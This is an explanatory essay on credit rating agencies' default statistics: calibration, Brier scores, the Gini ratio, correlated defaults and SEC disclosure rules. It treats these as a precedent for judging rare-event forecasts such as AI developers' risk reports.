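# Credit rating agencies' published default statistics as a precedent for scoring rare-event forecasts

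## Credit ratings as forecasts, and how forecasts are scored

A credit rating is a letter grade, from AAA down to C, that ranks how likely a borrower or a security is to default. Default means failing to pay what was promised, and it includes distressed exchanges, in which lenders to a struggling borrower accept less than they were promised. Companies, banks, cities and national governments all carry ratings, and so do securities that pass on the payments from large pools of home loans. Agencies have graded debt this way for more than a century, and they publish tables that count how many borrowers at each grade later defaulted. Because borrowers with good grades rarely default, the tables are a long public record of rare-event forecasts and their outcomes. They are a precedent for judging other warnings about rare events, including the risk reports in which developers of artificial intelligence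 (AI) state how dangerous they judge their models to be, and why.

The two largest rating agencies define their grades in words, without attaching a probability to any of them. S&P Global Ratings (2025), the largest, describes an AAA borrower's capacity to pay as extremely strong, an AA borrower's as very strong, an A borrower's as strong and a BBB borrower's as adequate. It describes a CCC borrower as already vulnerable and a CC borrower as virtually certain to default. Plus and minus signs mark finer steps. Grades of BBB- or better count as investment grade, and grades of BB+ or worse as speculative grade. Moody's, the second-largest agency, labels its grades differently (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on) but uses much the same scale.

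The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) counted ten registered agencies at the end of 2024, known in US law as nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs). Of the 2.1 million ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, S&P had issued 49.96%, Moody's 31.73% and Fitch 12.46%. The borrower usually pays for the rating, which creates a conflict of interest that reached the courts after 2008. Most issuers that Moody's rates have agreed to fees of between $1,000 and about $5 million. Investors use the ratings, and S&P Global's *Understanding Credit Ratings* lists mutual funds, pension funds, insurance companies and university endowments among them. Ratings also help determine how much capital insurers must hold against an investment. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (Structured Finance Association, 2025) reports that a rating automatically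 determines the regulatory grade of roughly 80% of US insurers' fixed-income securities. Yet the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings, and its staff do not assess their quality.

### What a rating claims

S&P Global Ratings (2009, republished 2018) describes its ratings as relative rankings and "not measures of absolute default probability". The company's *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* explains that an AA bond can still default, and that the agency only thinks it less likely to do so than a BBB bond. Moody's, in *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023), calls its ratings opinions of "ordinal, horizon-free credit risk". "Ordinal" means that only the order of the grades counts. "Horizon-free" means that a grade is not tied to any period of time, so it cannot be a probability of default, which differs between one year and ten.

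Moody's gives a practical reason for not tying each letter to a fixed default rate. It would have to downgrade large numbers of borrowers before every recession and then reverse most of the changes soon afterwards. In S&P's data for 1981 to 2008, an average of 7.28% of companies graded B defaulted within a year, but the rate was 16.25% in 1991 and zero in 2007. S&P calls it a misuse of its statistics to treat the average as a particular borrower's probability of default.

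This position is also convenient for the agencies, because a ranking cannot be wrong about the level of risk. If defaults tripled at every grade in the same year, the order of the grades would stay the same, and S&P judges its ratings chiefly by how well they ranked borrowers who defaulted below those who did not, usually over one year.

Still, S&P gives its ratings some absolute meaning. It wants a given letter to mean roughly the same thing for a Wisconsin school district as for a British mortgage security, so it ties each letter to a hypothetical slump. An AAA borrower should be able to survive something like the Great Depression, when US output fell by 26.5% and unemployment reached 24.9%. A BBB borrower should survive a fall in output of up to 3% with unemployment at 10%. These claims about absolute strength can turn out to be wrong, but S&P declines to say how likely a slump of each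 size is, so nobody can convert them into probabilities.

Users attach default probabilities to ratings even though the agencies' definitions don't. S&P Global, the parent company of the rating agency, charts the historical default rate for each grade, and an investor who sees that 0.28% of BBB companies defaulted in an average year will naturally use that figure as a forecast. The agencies do something similar in their own models. Moody's has a table of "idealized" default rates, which it built in 1989 and had not revised by 2023, and some of its models need the table to convert ratings into numbers. For four middle grades, the table's ten-year rates equal the historical rates for companies with those grades between 1970 and 1989. For Aaa and Aa2, the two highest grades whose rates it set directly, Moody's chose rates below the historical ones. Moody's stresses that the table is a benchmark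 for modelling and that it does not expect actual defaults to match it, but a model that converts a rating into one of these rates is still using the rating as a default probability.

It is fair to treat ratings as forecasts, but the agencies' claim is about the ranking of credit risk, and readers mostly infer the default probabilities themselves.

### Calibration and discrimination

Those two readings of a rating correspond to calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either one without the other. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 10% of the events given a 10% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher risk to the cases that go on to fail than to those that don't.

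*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal election in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. The first forecaster knows nothing about the cardinals and gives each a 1% chance. Since one in 100 wins, this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish one cardinal from another. The second forecaster follows church politics and gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% against a forecast of 10%, and none of the others do. The second forecaster is therefore badly calibrated by this measure, although anyone with an interest in the result would rather have had the second forecast.

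At most one of the five front-runners could become pope, so the winning share among them had to be 20% or zero and could not have been 10%, however good the forecast was. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts at each level of probability and enough events among them. Agencies that grade thousands of companies every year can meet that condition, at least for the lower grades, but a forecaster who warns of a single catastrophe cannot.

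If an agency gave every company the same grade, and readers took that grade to mean the average default rate, its ratings would be calibrated but useless for choosing between bonds. An agency that ranked companies perfectly would have excellent discrimination even if defaults ran at three times the usual rate, but an investor who had set aside money based on the usual rate would have only a third of the money needed.

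### The Brier score, and why rare events defeat it

Separate checks of calibration and discrimination don't settle which of two forecasters is better overall, so forecasters are compared using scoring rules. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Simple accuracy doesn't provide this incentive. If a forecast counts as right whenever it falls on the correct side of 50%, someone who believes a company has a 1% chance of default gets the same score by announcing 0% or 40%.

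A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 1% chance of defaulting within the year. The score is 0.0001 if the company does not default and 0.9801 if it does. If 1% is the true chance, the expected score is 0.0099. Announcing 0% or 2% while believing 1% would raise the expected score to 0.0100, so the honest forecast is better by only 0.0001.

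That tiny margin is the problem. Take 1,000 companies, of which ten default, and four forecasters who each give every company the same probability.

| Stated chance of default | Score for a company that pays | Score for a company that defaults | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.01000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998001 | 0.00998 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.00990 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 | 0.01030 |

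The forecaster who said 0.1% understated the risk tenfold, and a bank that relied on that figure would have set aside only a tenth of its expected losses. This error worsens the average score by just 0.00008. Even the forecaster who called default impossible comes within about 1% of the best score in the table.

Chance can easily outweigh gaps of that size. If the true chance of default is 1% and companies default independently, it takes about 2,000 forecasts for the expected gap between the 0.1% forecaster and the 1% forecaster to reach twice its standard error, a rough threshold for telling a real difference from noise. With only 100 companies, the chance that none default is more than one in three. In that case, the forecaster who said 0% gets a perfect score, and the one who correctly said 1% comes third, behind the one who said 0.1%.

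Other scores help only in part. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a default occurs, the penalty is 6.9 for a 0.1% forecast and 4.6 for a 1% forecast. If no default occurs, the penalties are 0.001 and 0.010. Under either rule, almost all of the difference in score between a careless forecaster and a careful one appears only when a default occurs.

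Averaging rare events with common ones makes the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and assigns 50% to each coin-toss question, for an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin-toss questions, and scores about 0.1. The second forecaster gets the better score, even though the first would be more useful to someone who buys forecasts to protect against the rare events.

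### One borrower failing, and many failing together

All of these scores treat each forecast as a separate test, but many of the losses that matter most depend on joint events, in which several things happen together, such as a fifth of the loans in a pool defaulting.

Two school classes of thirty pupils show the difference between forecasting individual events and forecasting how many will happen together. Every pupil in both classes misses one day in twenty. In the first class, pupils walk from separate homes and miss school for separate reasons, so one or two are absent on a typical day and half the class is never absent at once. In the second, all the pupils take the same bus and miss school only when it breaks down, so the whole class is absent together. A forecaster who gives each pupil a 5% chance of absence tomorrow is perfectly calibrated for both classes. But forecasting the chance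 that at least half the class will be absent requires knowing about the shared bus, which can't be inferred from any single pupil's attendance record.

Most real classes mix the two. Colds keep a few children at home every week, and the bus fails perhaps once in ten years. A teacher who checks a forecaster's predictions over one ordinary year will find an excellent record based on hundreds of absences, but will learn nothing about how well the forecaster predicts bus failures, because the bus ran every day.

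A company may default because it lost a lawsuit, which is little evidence about other borrowers, but a recession or a fall in house prices can hurt many borrowers at once. To estimate the risk that a fifth of the loans in a pool fail, an agency therefore needs both the default risk of each loan and an assumption about how strongly the loans tend to fail together, called default correlation. A record of individual defaults in good years provides little evidence for checking that assumption.

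A good record is also weaker evidence when the outcomes share a cause. Paleka and colleagues point out that the result of the 2024 US presidential election bore on a great many forecasting questions about 2025. A forecaster who simply assumed one winner could do very well or very badly on all of them, so hundreds of questions would amount to something closer to one test. Similarly, a thousand companies paying their debts through the same calm year is good evidence only about calm years. S&P says it would expect only very long periods, covering several economic cycles, to show whether borrowers with the same grade in different markets default at similar rates.

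Rating agencies, with other people's money at stake, have faced the question of what a good record on frequent events shows about a rare event in which many things fail together, and they have published their default counts. AI developers now face a version of this question, because minor incidents with their models are common enough to score but the catastrophes in their risk reports are too rare.

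## Corporate ratings since 1981: a record that held up

S&P's record of corporate defaults begins in 1981, and the agency publishes an updated edition every year. US and EU rules now require agencies to publish such statistics. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), the March 2025 edition, covers industrial companies, utilities, banks and insurers worldwide through 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 3,556 defaults in 44 years.

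### From a list of companies to a default rate

S&P calculates each year's default rate from a cohort of all the companies that have an S&P rating on 1 January. The rate is the share of that cohort that defaults by 31 December. Vazza and Kraemer (2013), in the 2012 edition of *Default, Transition, and Recovery*, report that 235 of the 5,749 companies in the 2009 cohort defaulted, a rate of 4.09%.

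That edition lists 266 defaults for 2009, so the rate left out 31 of them. S&P Global Ratings explains in its US study that the rate excludes a company's default if S&P withdrew its rating before 1 January of that year. The rate also excludes companies that were first rated and defaulted within the same year. These rules left out 15 of 145 defaulters in 2024 and 599 over the whole record, about one in six.

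The exclusion is reasonable because a company without a rating has no forecast to test. But it could make the record look better than it is if troubled companies tend to give up their ratings before they default, and the published rates cannot show whether they do.

The date used to classify companies also affects the statistics. The Swedish property developer Samhällsbyggnadsbolaget i Norden had an investment-grade rating one year before it first defaulted in March 2024. By 1 January 2024 it had dropped to speculative grade, so the statistics count it as a speculative-grade default. The only investment-grade default in the 2024 count is a company whose rating is confidential.

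The default rate gives every company equal weight, whatever it owes. The investment bank Lehman Brothers defaulted on $144 billion in 2008, a third of all the debt that defaulted that year, but it is one company among more than 5,700 in the rate. Someone who held every bond in proportion to its size would have had a much worse 2008 than the default rate suggests. The same borrower can also appear more than once, because S&P treats a company that emerges from default as a new one. Texas Competitive Electric Holdings, for example, was the largest defaulter in 2011, 2013 and 2014.

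S&P averages across years by weighting each year by the number of companies on its list, which is the same as dividing total defaults by total company-years. The list grew from 1,349 companies in 1981 to about 6,800 in 2024, so recent years count more in the average.

To calculate default rates over longer periods, S&P finds the share of surviving companies at each grade that default each year, then multiplies the yearly survival rates together. Suppose 3% of companies at some grade default in the first year and 4% of the survivors default in the second. The share that has not defaulted is 0.97 × 0.96, or 93.1%, so the two-year cumulative default rate is 6.9%.

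S&P also publishes transition matrices, which show how companies' ratings changed over a period. Each row is a starting grade and each column is an ending grade, with further columns for defaults and withdrawn ratings, so every row adds up to 100%. In 2009, across all grades, S&P left 64.2% of ratings unchanged, raised 4.6%, lowered 18.6% and withdrew 8.4%. Another 4.1% of companies defaulted.

The matrix helps explain how a grade can have no defaults within one year but some within five. Suppose that each year a tenth of top-rated companies slip to a low grade, and that 5% of companies at the low grade default. No top-rated company defaults in the first year, but 0.5% of the original group have defaulted by the end of the second. Likewise, no company rated AAA on 1 January of any year has defaulted within the following year, but S&P Global gives the grade a five-year default rate of 0.34%.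 Eastman Kodak, which started out with an AAA rating, took 29 years to default.

### The rates, grade by grade

This table gives one-year default rates in percent from S&P Global Ratings' edition for 2024. Each letter includes its plus and minus grades, so B covers B+, B and B-.

| Rating on 1 January | Average, 1981–2024 | Lowest year | Highest year | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
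| AAA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AA | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| BBB | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| BB | 0.56 | 0.00 | 4.24 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| B | 2.93 | 0.25 | 13.84 | 0.25 | 4.09 | 10.87 |
| CCC/C | 26.12 | 0.00 | 49.46 | 15.24 | 27.27 | 49.46 |

Average default rates rise at every step down the scale, and by larger multiples towards the bottom. BB companies have defaulted four times as often as BBB companies, B companies five times as often as BB companies, and CCC companies nine times as often as B companies. Of the 2,957 defaulters that had a rating on 1 January, 91 (about 3%) were investment grade.

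In 37 of the 44 individual years, too, no grade had a lower default rate than the grade above it. Six of the seven exceptions depend on one or two companies. In 2004, for example, one A company defaulted and no BBB company did. Only 1982 looks like a real reversal, with 4.24% of BB companies defaulting compared with 3.18% of B companies.

Newer figures fit the pattern. Defaults fell by 19% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026), a guide from an Australian bond broker, reports that no company with an investment-grade rating defaulted that year, though one defaulter had held such a rating the year before. KBRA, a smaller agency with its own scale and a shorter record, has found the same ordering. Its ten-year default rate below investment grade is nearly 18 times its investment-grade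 rate, in data for 2011 to 2025 that include structured securities as well as companies (KBRA, 2026).

### The Gini ratio, worked through

S&P measures how well its ratings ranked companies with the Gini ratio, which compares the ratings' ordering with a perfect one. The easiest way to calculate it is to pair every company that defaulted with every company that didn't, then subtract the share of pairs in which the defaulter had the higher rating from the share in which it had the lower rating. Pairs with equal ratings add nothing to either share. The ratio is 100% if every defaulter was rated below every survivor, and would be around zero if ratings were assigned at random.

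The 2024 cohort shows how the split between speculative and investment grade contributes to a high Gini ratio. S&P's counts and rates imply that about 3,270 companies were speculative grade on 1 January and about 3,530 were investment grade. Of the 130 defaulters, 129 were speculative grade, but so were 47% of the survivors. If S&P had used only those two grades, then across all pairs of one defaulter and one survivor, the defaulter would have had the lower grade in 52.5% and the higher grade in 0.4%. The Gini ratio would have been about 52%.

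S&P rated about 340 companies CCC or lower. They made up 5% of the list but included 97 of the 130 defaulters, and treating them as a third grade raises the ratio to about 84%, compared with 89.4% for the full scale with pluses and minuses. So most of the score in 2024 came from putting a few hundred companies in a category that S&P defines as already vulnerable. That is useful to a lender, but easier than telling which of several thousand healthy companies will fail.

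S&P's ratings rank companies by default risk less accurately over longer horizons. The weighted average Gini ratio since 1981 is 82.9% over one year, 75.1% over three, 71.7% over five and 69.2% over seven. For financial companies, the seven-year ratio is 59.7%, and the one-year ratio varies more from year to year, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points against 5.8 for other companies.

### 2008 and 2009

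The financial crisis was the hardest test in the record. The speculative-grade default rate rose from 0.91% in 2007 to 3.71% in 2008 and 9.89% in 2009. No investment-grade companies defaulted in 2006 or 2007, but 14 did in 2008 (0.42%) and 11 in 2009 (0.33%).

No grade had a lower default rate than the grade above it in 2008 or 2009, although AA and A tied at 0.38% in 2008. No AAA company defaulted in either year, while almost half the companies rated CCC or C at the start of 2009 defaulted that year.

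But the ranking was weaker in 2008 than the rest of the record would suggest. Of that year's 103 rated defaulters, 14 were investment-grade companies. The crisis began among highly rated financial firms, and Lehman was the largest of those that failed. The Gini ratio from the two-grade calculation fell from about 60% in 2007 to 46% in 2008, then recovered to 58% in 2009 as the recession spread to the weak industrial companies that agencies had long rated as risky.

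The crisis also tested S&P's claim about absolute strength. US output fell by about 4% in the recession and unemployment peaked at 10%, so the slump was slightly worse than the one S&P expects a BBB borrower to survive. Even so, only about 0.5% of BBB companies defaulted in each year of the crisis, though that was several times the long-run average.

The ratings continued to discriminate between safer and riskier companies, but their calibration did not hold up. A bank that had used the long-run average of 2.93% as its 2009 default forecast for B-rated companies would have seen almost four times as many defaults as it expected.

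### A letter is not a fixed probability

The 2009 result was not an isolated case. The default rate for B companies has ranged from 0.25% in 2007 to 13.84% in 1991, a factor of 55. B companies defaulted less often in 2007 than BBB companies did in 2002, when the BBB rate was 0.99%. Ratings rank companies by risk within a year but don't predict how high that year's default rates will be.

Corporate defaults vary more from year to year than they would if companies failed independently. Vazza and Kraemer give a weighted average default rate of 1.55% for all rated companies from 1981 to 2012. At that rate, 89 of the 5,749 companies rated for 2009 would have defaulted. With independent failures, the count would fall between about 70 and 108 in 19 years out of 20. The actual number was 235 in 2009 and 21 two years earlier, with nearly the same number of rated companies. Recessions and credit booms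 account for the extra variation because they affect most companies at once.

The long-run average also changes. In the edition for 2012, the average one-year default rate was 0.22% for BBB companies and 4.28% for B companies. Twelve years later, both had fallen by about a third, to 0.14% and 2.93%, mainly because most of the years in between were calm and the lists of rated companies were long. Sheridan reports a similar drift over five-year periods: the rate for BBB-, the lowest investment grade, was 3.44% in 2019 and is 2.31% now. An investor who uses the average as a probability of default is forecasting that the economy over the next few years will resemble a mixture of past years, weighted toward recent ones.

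### The empty cell at the top

Since 1981, no company rated AAA on 1 January has defaulted by the end of that year. How strongly this record supports a default probability at or near zero depends on how many independent chances there were for a default.

Let *p* be the true chance that an AAA company defaults within a year, and suppose the record covers *n* independent company-years. The chance of seeing no defaults is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. By the usual 95% standard, we can reject any value of *p* that would make a record with no defaults less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the largest value we can't reject is about 3/*n*.

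Suppose an average of 100 companies held an AAA rating each 1 January. Over 44 years that makes 4,400 company-years, so the bound is 3/4,400, or about 0.07%. That is higher than the average default rate for A companies (0.05%) and more than three times the rate for AA companies (0.02%). On this evidence alone, we couldn't say that AAA companies are safer than A companies. Lowering the bound to the AA rate would take 15,000 company-years, or 150 years at 100 companies a year.

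This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every company-year as a separate trial. Many AAA companies hold the grade for years, so the same firms appear in the record repeatedly. More importantly, they all share the same economy. If AAA companies default only in a slump severe enough to bring down many of them together, then each year is one trial, however many companies hold the grade. In that case, 44 years without such a slump only put an upper bound of about 3/44, or 7%, on its annual probability.

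The same column of zeros is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of 0.07% or 7%, a hundredfold difference, and the choice between them rests on an assumption about how the defaults are linked. The true position is presumably somewhere in between, since companies also fail for reasons of their own. But the claim S&P makes for AAA is about the extreme case, that such a borrower could survive something like the Great Depression. Nothing since 1981 has come close to that, so the record has yet to test the claim. (AAA structured securities have fared worse, with a five-year default rate of 3.49%, ten times the corporate figure.)

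### The past changes too

One might expect at least that old figures stay put. They don't, as a comparison of the editions for 2012 and 2024 makes plain.

| Figure | Edition for 2012 | Edition for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative-grade default rate, 2009 | 9.60% | 9.89% |
| Speculative-grade default rate, 2008 | 3.61% | 3.71% |
| B default rate, 2009 | 10.56% | 10.87% |
| CCC/C default rate, 1996 | 4.17% | 8.00% |
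| BB default rate, 1986 | 1.31% | 0.88% |
| A default rate, 1989 | 0.00% | 0.18% |
| Companies on the list, 1981 | 1,385 | 1,349 |

The speculative-grade default rate differs between the two editions in 29 of the 32 years that both cover. The later edition's rate is higher in 26 of those years and lower in three, so S&P's revisions mostly made its record look slightly worse. Often the number of defaults stayed the same while the number of rated companies fell. For 2008, for example, both editions count 89 speculative-grade defaults, but the later one counts about 65 fewer speculative-grade companies.

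None of these changes alters the ranking, and most are tiny. The edition for 2012 showed no defaults among A companies in 1989. By the edition for 2024, S&P had added one investment-grade default to that year, and the A rate was 0.18%. A single reclassified company can therefore turn a zero in the upper grades into a positive rate, which matters when reading the AAA column. S&P also owns the database used to test its forecasts.

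### Ranking risk, and trailing the market

The agencies claim that their ratings rank credit risk, and for companies the evidence is strong. Vazza and Kraemer say that every S&P default study has found defaults to be less frequent at higher ratings, and the finding holds across several recessions and one near-collapse of the banking system. S&P was grading its own work, but bankruptcies and missed payments are public, and KBRA found the same ordering with its own ratings.

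Critics say that ratings trail the market, and that bond and share prices have usually fallen by the time an agency lowers a grade. Their standard example is Enron, an energy trader and the largest corporate defaulter of 2001. The three big agencies kept it at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy that December, when its share price had already fallen from about $90 to about $4. Lehman still had an A rating from S&P when it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008.

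Two companies are too few to generalize from, but S&P's yearly totals also suggest that its ratings move late. In 2007, just before the crisis, S&P raised 13.2% of its corporate ratings, the highest share in the 32 years that Vazza and Kraemer cover, and lowered 9.1%. It lowered 15.5% in 2008 and 18.6% in 2009, as companies were defaulting. The 2024 data also show late downgrades. About three-quarters of that year's defaulters were in the CCC/C category on 1 January, and nearly 92% had a rating of CCC+ or lower before they defaulted, so S&P downgraded roughly one defaulter in six to that level during the year.

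Some of this delay is deliberate. Moody's is reluctant to downgrade companies in bulk before every recession, and many investors would rather not have to sell bonds every time the economy weakens. A rating that moves slowly can still rank companies well, so the two claims are easier to reconcile than the agencies and their critics suggest.

S&P's study can't show how far ratings lag the market, because it compares ratings with defaults and not with market prices. Its yearly default rates and one-year Gini ratios also don't reflect rating changes during the year, since they use the rating each company held on 1 January. Enron counts as one of the seven investment-grade defaults of 2001, and it would still count as one if S&P had cut its rating to CCC in February.

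## Rules that make agencies publish their record, and ratings that escape them

S&P decides what to count in its own default study and how to average it. US law requires every NRSRO to publish a plainer set of default and transition tables, updated each year, in a format that the SEC prescribes. That format took nearly a decade to settle and still leaves large gaps, and some ratings are left out of the tables altogether.

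### How the US duty grew

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 created the registration system for NRSROs and made performance statistics part of the application. An agency had to show how its ratings had performed over short, medium and long periods, and update the figures within 90 days of the end of each year. The SEC's rules of June 2007 put these statistics in Exhibit 1 of Form NRSRO, the registration form, but let each agency choose how to calculate them. Commenters had opposed a standard method because agencies arrive at their ratings in different ways, according to the SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014), the release that explains the current rules.

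In February 2009 the SEC narrowed that freedom by requiring agencies to give transition and default rates over one, three and ten years for each class of ratings they had registered (financial institutions, insurers, companies, asset-backed securities and governments). Agencies could still choose how to calculate the rates, and in 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that their differing methods limited investors' ability to compare rating agencies.

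Some agencies used a single cohort. For a three-year default rate at the end of 2009, they took the companies they had rated at the end of 2006 and counted the defaults over the next three years. Others calculated the three-year rate for many starting dates, in some cases going back to 1981, and published the average. The GAO considered both methods valid, but for S&P's B-rated companies, the 2009 rate was almost four times the long-run average, so two agencies with identical records could have published figures that far apart.

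The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform law after the financial crisis, added section 15E(q) to the Securities Exchange Act. This section directs the SEC to make agencies disclose their initial ratings and all later changes, so that users can evaluate accuracy and compare agencies. The information must be free, easy to find on the agency's website and clear to investors of varying sophistication, and it must include ratings that the agency has withdrawn.

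The SEC proposed rules in May 2011 and adopted them in 2014. Since January 2015, every NRSRO has had to use a single cohort and report its one-, three- and ten-year results in a standard table. The SEC also split asset-backed ratings into seven groups, including RMBS, CDOs and CLOs (securities backed by home mortgages, by other debt securities and by corporate loans). The GAO had pointed out that a single figure for such different products might be of little use. DBRS, a Canadian agency, objected that many agencies had too few ratings in each group to produce statistically significant results. The SEC replied that each table would include the number of ratings it covered, so readers could judge the results for themselves.

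Using a single cohort makes agencies easier to compare but shortens the record. A ten-year table with data to the end of 2024 starts at the end of 2014. The last one to include 2009 ran from the end of 2008 to the end of 2018, so the tables that every agency must file in Exhibit 1 no longer cover the financial crisis or any other severe credit crisis. The GAO had said that a single cohort may be useful for predicting how ratings will perform under similar circumstances, and an average of many cohorts for predicting how they will perform under different ones. S&P still publishes its long averages.

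### Reading an Exhibit 1

Egan-Jones, a small US agency founded in 1995, is registered for its ratings of companies, insurers and financial institutions. Its *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) contains transition matrices for periods ending 31 December 2024. Each matrix has a column for the number of ratings at each grade at the start of the period, and separate columns for debts paid off and ratings withdrawn for any other reason.

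In the one-year table for companies, Egan-Jones rated 248 companies A- at the end of 2023. A year later, 202 of them (81.4%) were still at A-. Egan-Jones had upgraded one and downgraded 25, and it no longer rated the other 20.

The AAA row of the same table starts with two companies, so its default rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The three-year table starts with four AAA companies, the ten-year table with one, and the insurers' tables with none. Japan Credit Rating Agency's version of the same exhibit, *Credit ratings performance measurement statistics*, has more AAA ratings, but only seven among financial institutions and two among insurers.

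The calculation for S&P's AAA companies works here too, but the 3/*n* approximation is accurate only for large groups. For *n* borrowers, the exact upper limit after a year without defaults is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| One-year table to December 2024 | AAA ratings at the start | Highest default rate a clean year can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Egan-Jones, financial institutions | 1 | 95% |
| Egan-Jones, companies | 2 | 78% |
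| Japan Credit Rating Agency, insurers | 2 | 78% |
| Japan Credit Rating Agency, financial institutions | 7 | 35% |
| Japan Credit Rating Agency, companies | 19 | 15% |

People are confident that a Japanese AAA company has less than a 15% chance of defaulting within a year because of the companies' accounts and other agencies' much longer records. This table adds very little to that confidence.

The two agencies also rate different companies. At the end of 2023, 2,278 of Egan-Jones's 4,157 corporate ratings were speculative grade, compared with ten of Japan Credit Rating Agency's 621. Readers can put the two tables side by side because the format is standard, but they have little to compare at either end of the rating scale.

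### Paid off, withdrawn and defaulted

Ratings that end partway through the period cause a less obvious problem. Egan-Jones's ten-year table for companies starts with 1,138 ratings at the end of 2014. By the end of 2024, about a third had ended because the debt was paid off or the agency withdrew the rating. The share was 27% for companies rated A at the start and 55% for those rated B+, so riskier companies drop out of the record more often.

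Under the definitions the SEC proposed in 2011, a default counts even if the agency withdraws the rating that day or later, but this provision doesn't cover a company that defaults after losing its rating. Of Egan-Jones's 60 B+ companies, 33 left the table early. If all 33 defaulted, the true ten-year default rate could be as much as 55 percentage points above the published one.

The short-term ratings are a more extreme case. At the end of 2021, 238 companies held C, Egan-Jones's riskiest short-term grade. By the end of 2024, 97.5% of them had left the table, so the grade's published three-year default rate can't be higher than 2.5%. So many exits look more like the agency closing a line of business than 232 separate decisions, but the default rate is uninformative either way.

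The meaning of a default rate depends on whether the bonds that left the sample were paid off or had their ratings withdrawn. Suppose two agencies each start with 100 B-rated bonds and report that 10% defaulted within ten years. At agency X, another 60 bonds paid off in full and 30 are still outstanding. At agency Y, 60 bonds lost their ratings and nobody tracked what happened to them. The true ten-year default rate is 10% at X but could be anywhere from 10% to 70% at Y. A common correction leaves all exits out of the calculation, which gives 25% for both. That may be a reasonable guess for Y, but it is wrong for X, because the 60 bonds it leaves out are known to have paid in full.

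Agencies also define default differently. Japan Credit Rating Agency counts cases in which a lender forgives debt, or swaps it for shares, to relieve a struggling borrower. Egan-Jones's published definition covers missed payments and bankruptcy filings but does not mention such deals. The SEC's proposal would have made every agency count a missed payment as a default, whatever its own definition, but a borrower whose lenders agree to accept less may never miss a payment.

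### Rating histories and the European repository

Agencies calculate the tables in Exhibit 1 themselves, so US rules also require them to publish the history of individual ratings, showing the initial grade and the date of every later change. The SEC describes these files as "raw data" from which outsiders can calculate their own default and transition rates. They can, for example, average several cohorts or treat withdrawn ratings differently. Agencies may hold back a rating change for up to a year if the issuer paid for the rating, or up to two years if it did not, because some agencies earn their income by selling current ratings to subscribers.

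The histories don't include defaults that happen after an agency stops rating a company, so a reader has to find those elsewhere. That is feasible for companies with public bonds but much harder for private borrowers, whose missed payments may never become public.

In the EU, a 2009 regulation requires rating agencies to send data on their past performance to a central repository run by their supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The repository has been open to the public since 2012, and users can choose an agency, a type of rating and a period to get default and transition rates in a common format. ESMA also runs a separate platform that shows individual ratings, but not those that agencies sell only to paying investors. The regulation exempts private ratings that a client orders for its own use and does not intend to make public.

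### Private credit

That exemption matters more as private credit grows. Private credit is lending by investment funds, insurers and similar investors directly to companies, without a bank or a public bond issue. US insurers often want these loans rated because of the capital rules they face. The agency may give the rating only to the borrower and a few investors, in which case nobody else can check whether it was right.

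Agencies must publish statistics only for the classes in which they are registered, so some ratings also fall outside Exhibit 1. Egan-Jones rates asset-backed securities, the class that includes CLOs, but is not registered for them, and its Exhibit 1 has no table of defaults among them. In a voluntary update in October 2026, Egan-Jones put the median share of assets rated CCC+ or lower in its CLO deals at 6.1% and called this little changed or modestly lower. EconoTimes' *Egan-Jones Says Metrics in Rated CLOs Held Steady in September* (2026) points out that the update did not identify the period of comparison.

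Smaller agencies also tend to have shorter records. KBRA's figures start in 2011, after the crisis. Egan-Jones is older, but its corporate ratings grew from 1,138 at the end of 2014 to 4,157 at the end of 2023, so most of them are less than ten years old and have not been through a severe credit crisis. In 2025 it issued more than 3,200 ratings for private deals with about 25 analysts (Stenlund 2026, *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*). That is about 130 ratings per analyst, or one every two working days. The agency's Exhibit 1 does not separate private ratings from public ones, so even a complete table would not show how the private ones performed.

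The dispute over private credit sharpened in September 2025, when Tricolor, a Texas company that sold used cars on credit, and First Brands, a maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy. Some bonds backed by Tricolor's car loans had been rated AAA, and US prosecutors later charged the company's founder with fraud. The Tricolor case drew attention to loans whose quality outsiders can't easily check, but it is weak evidence against private ratings in particular, because the bonds were publicly rated and a determined fraud can fool any agency.

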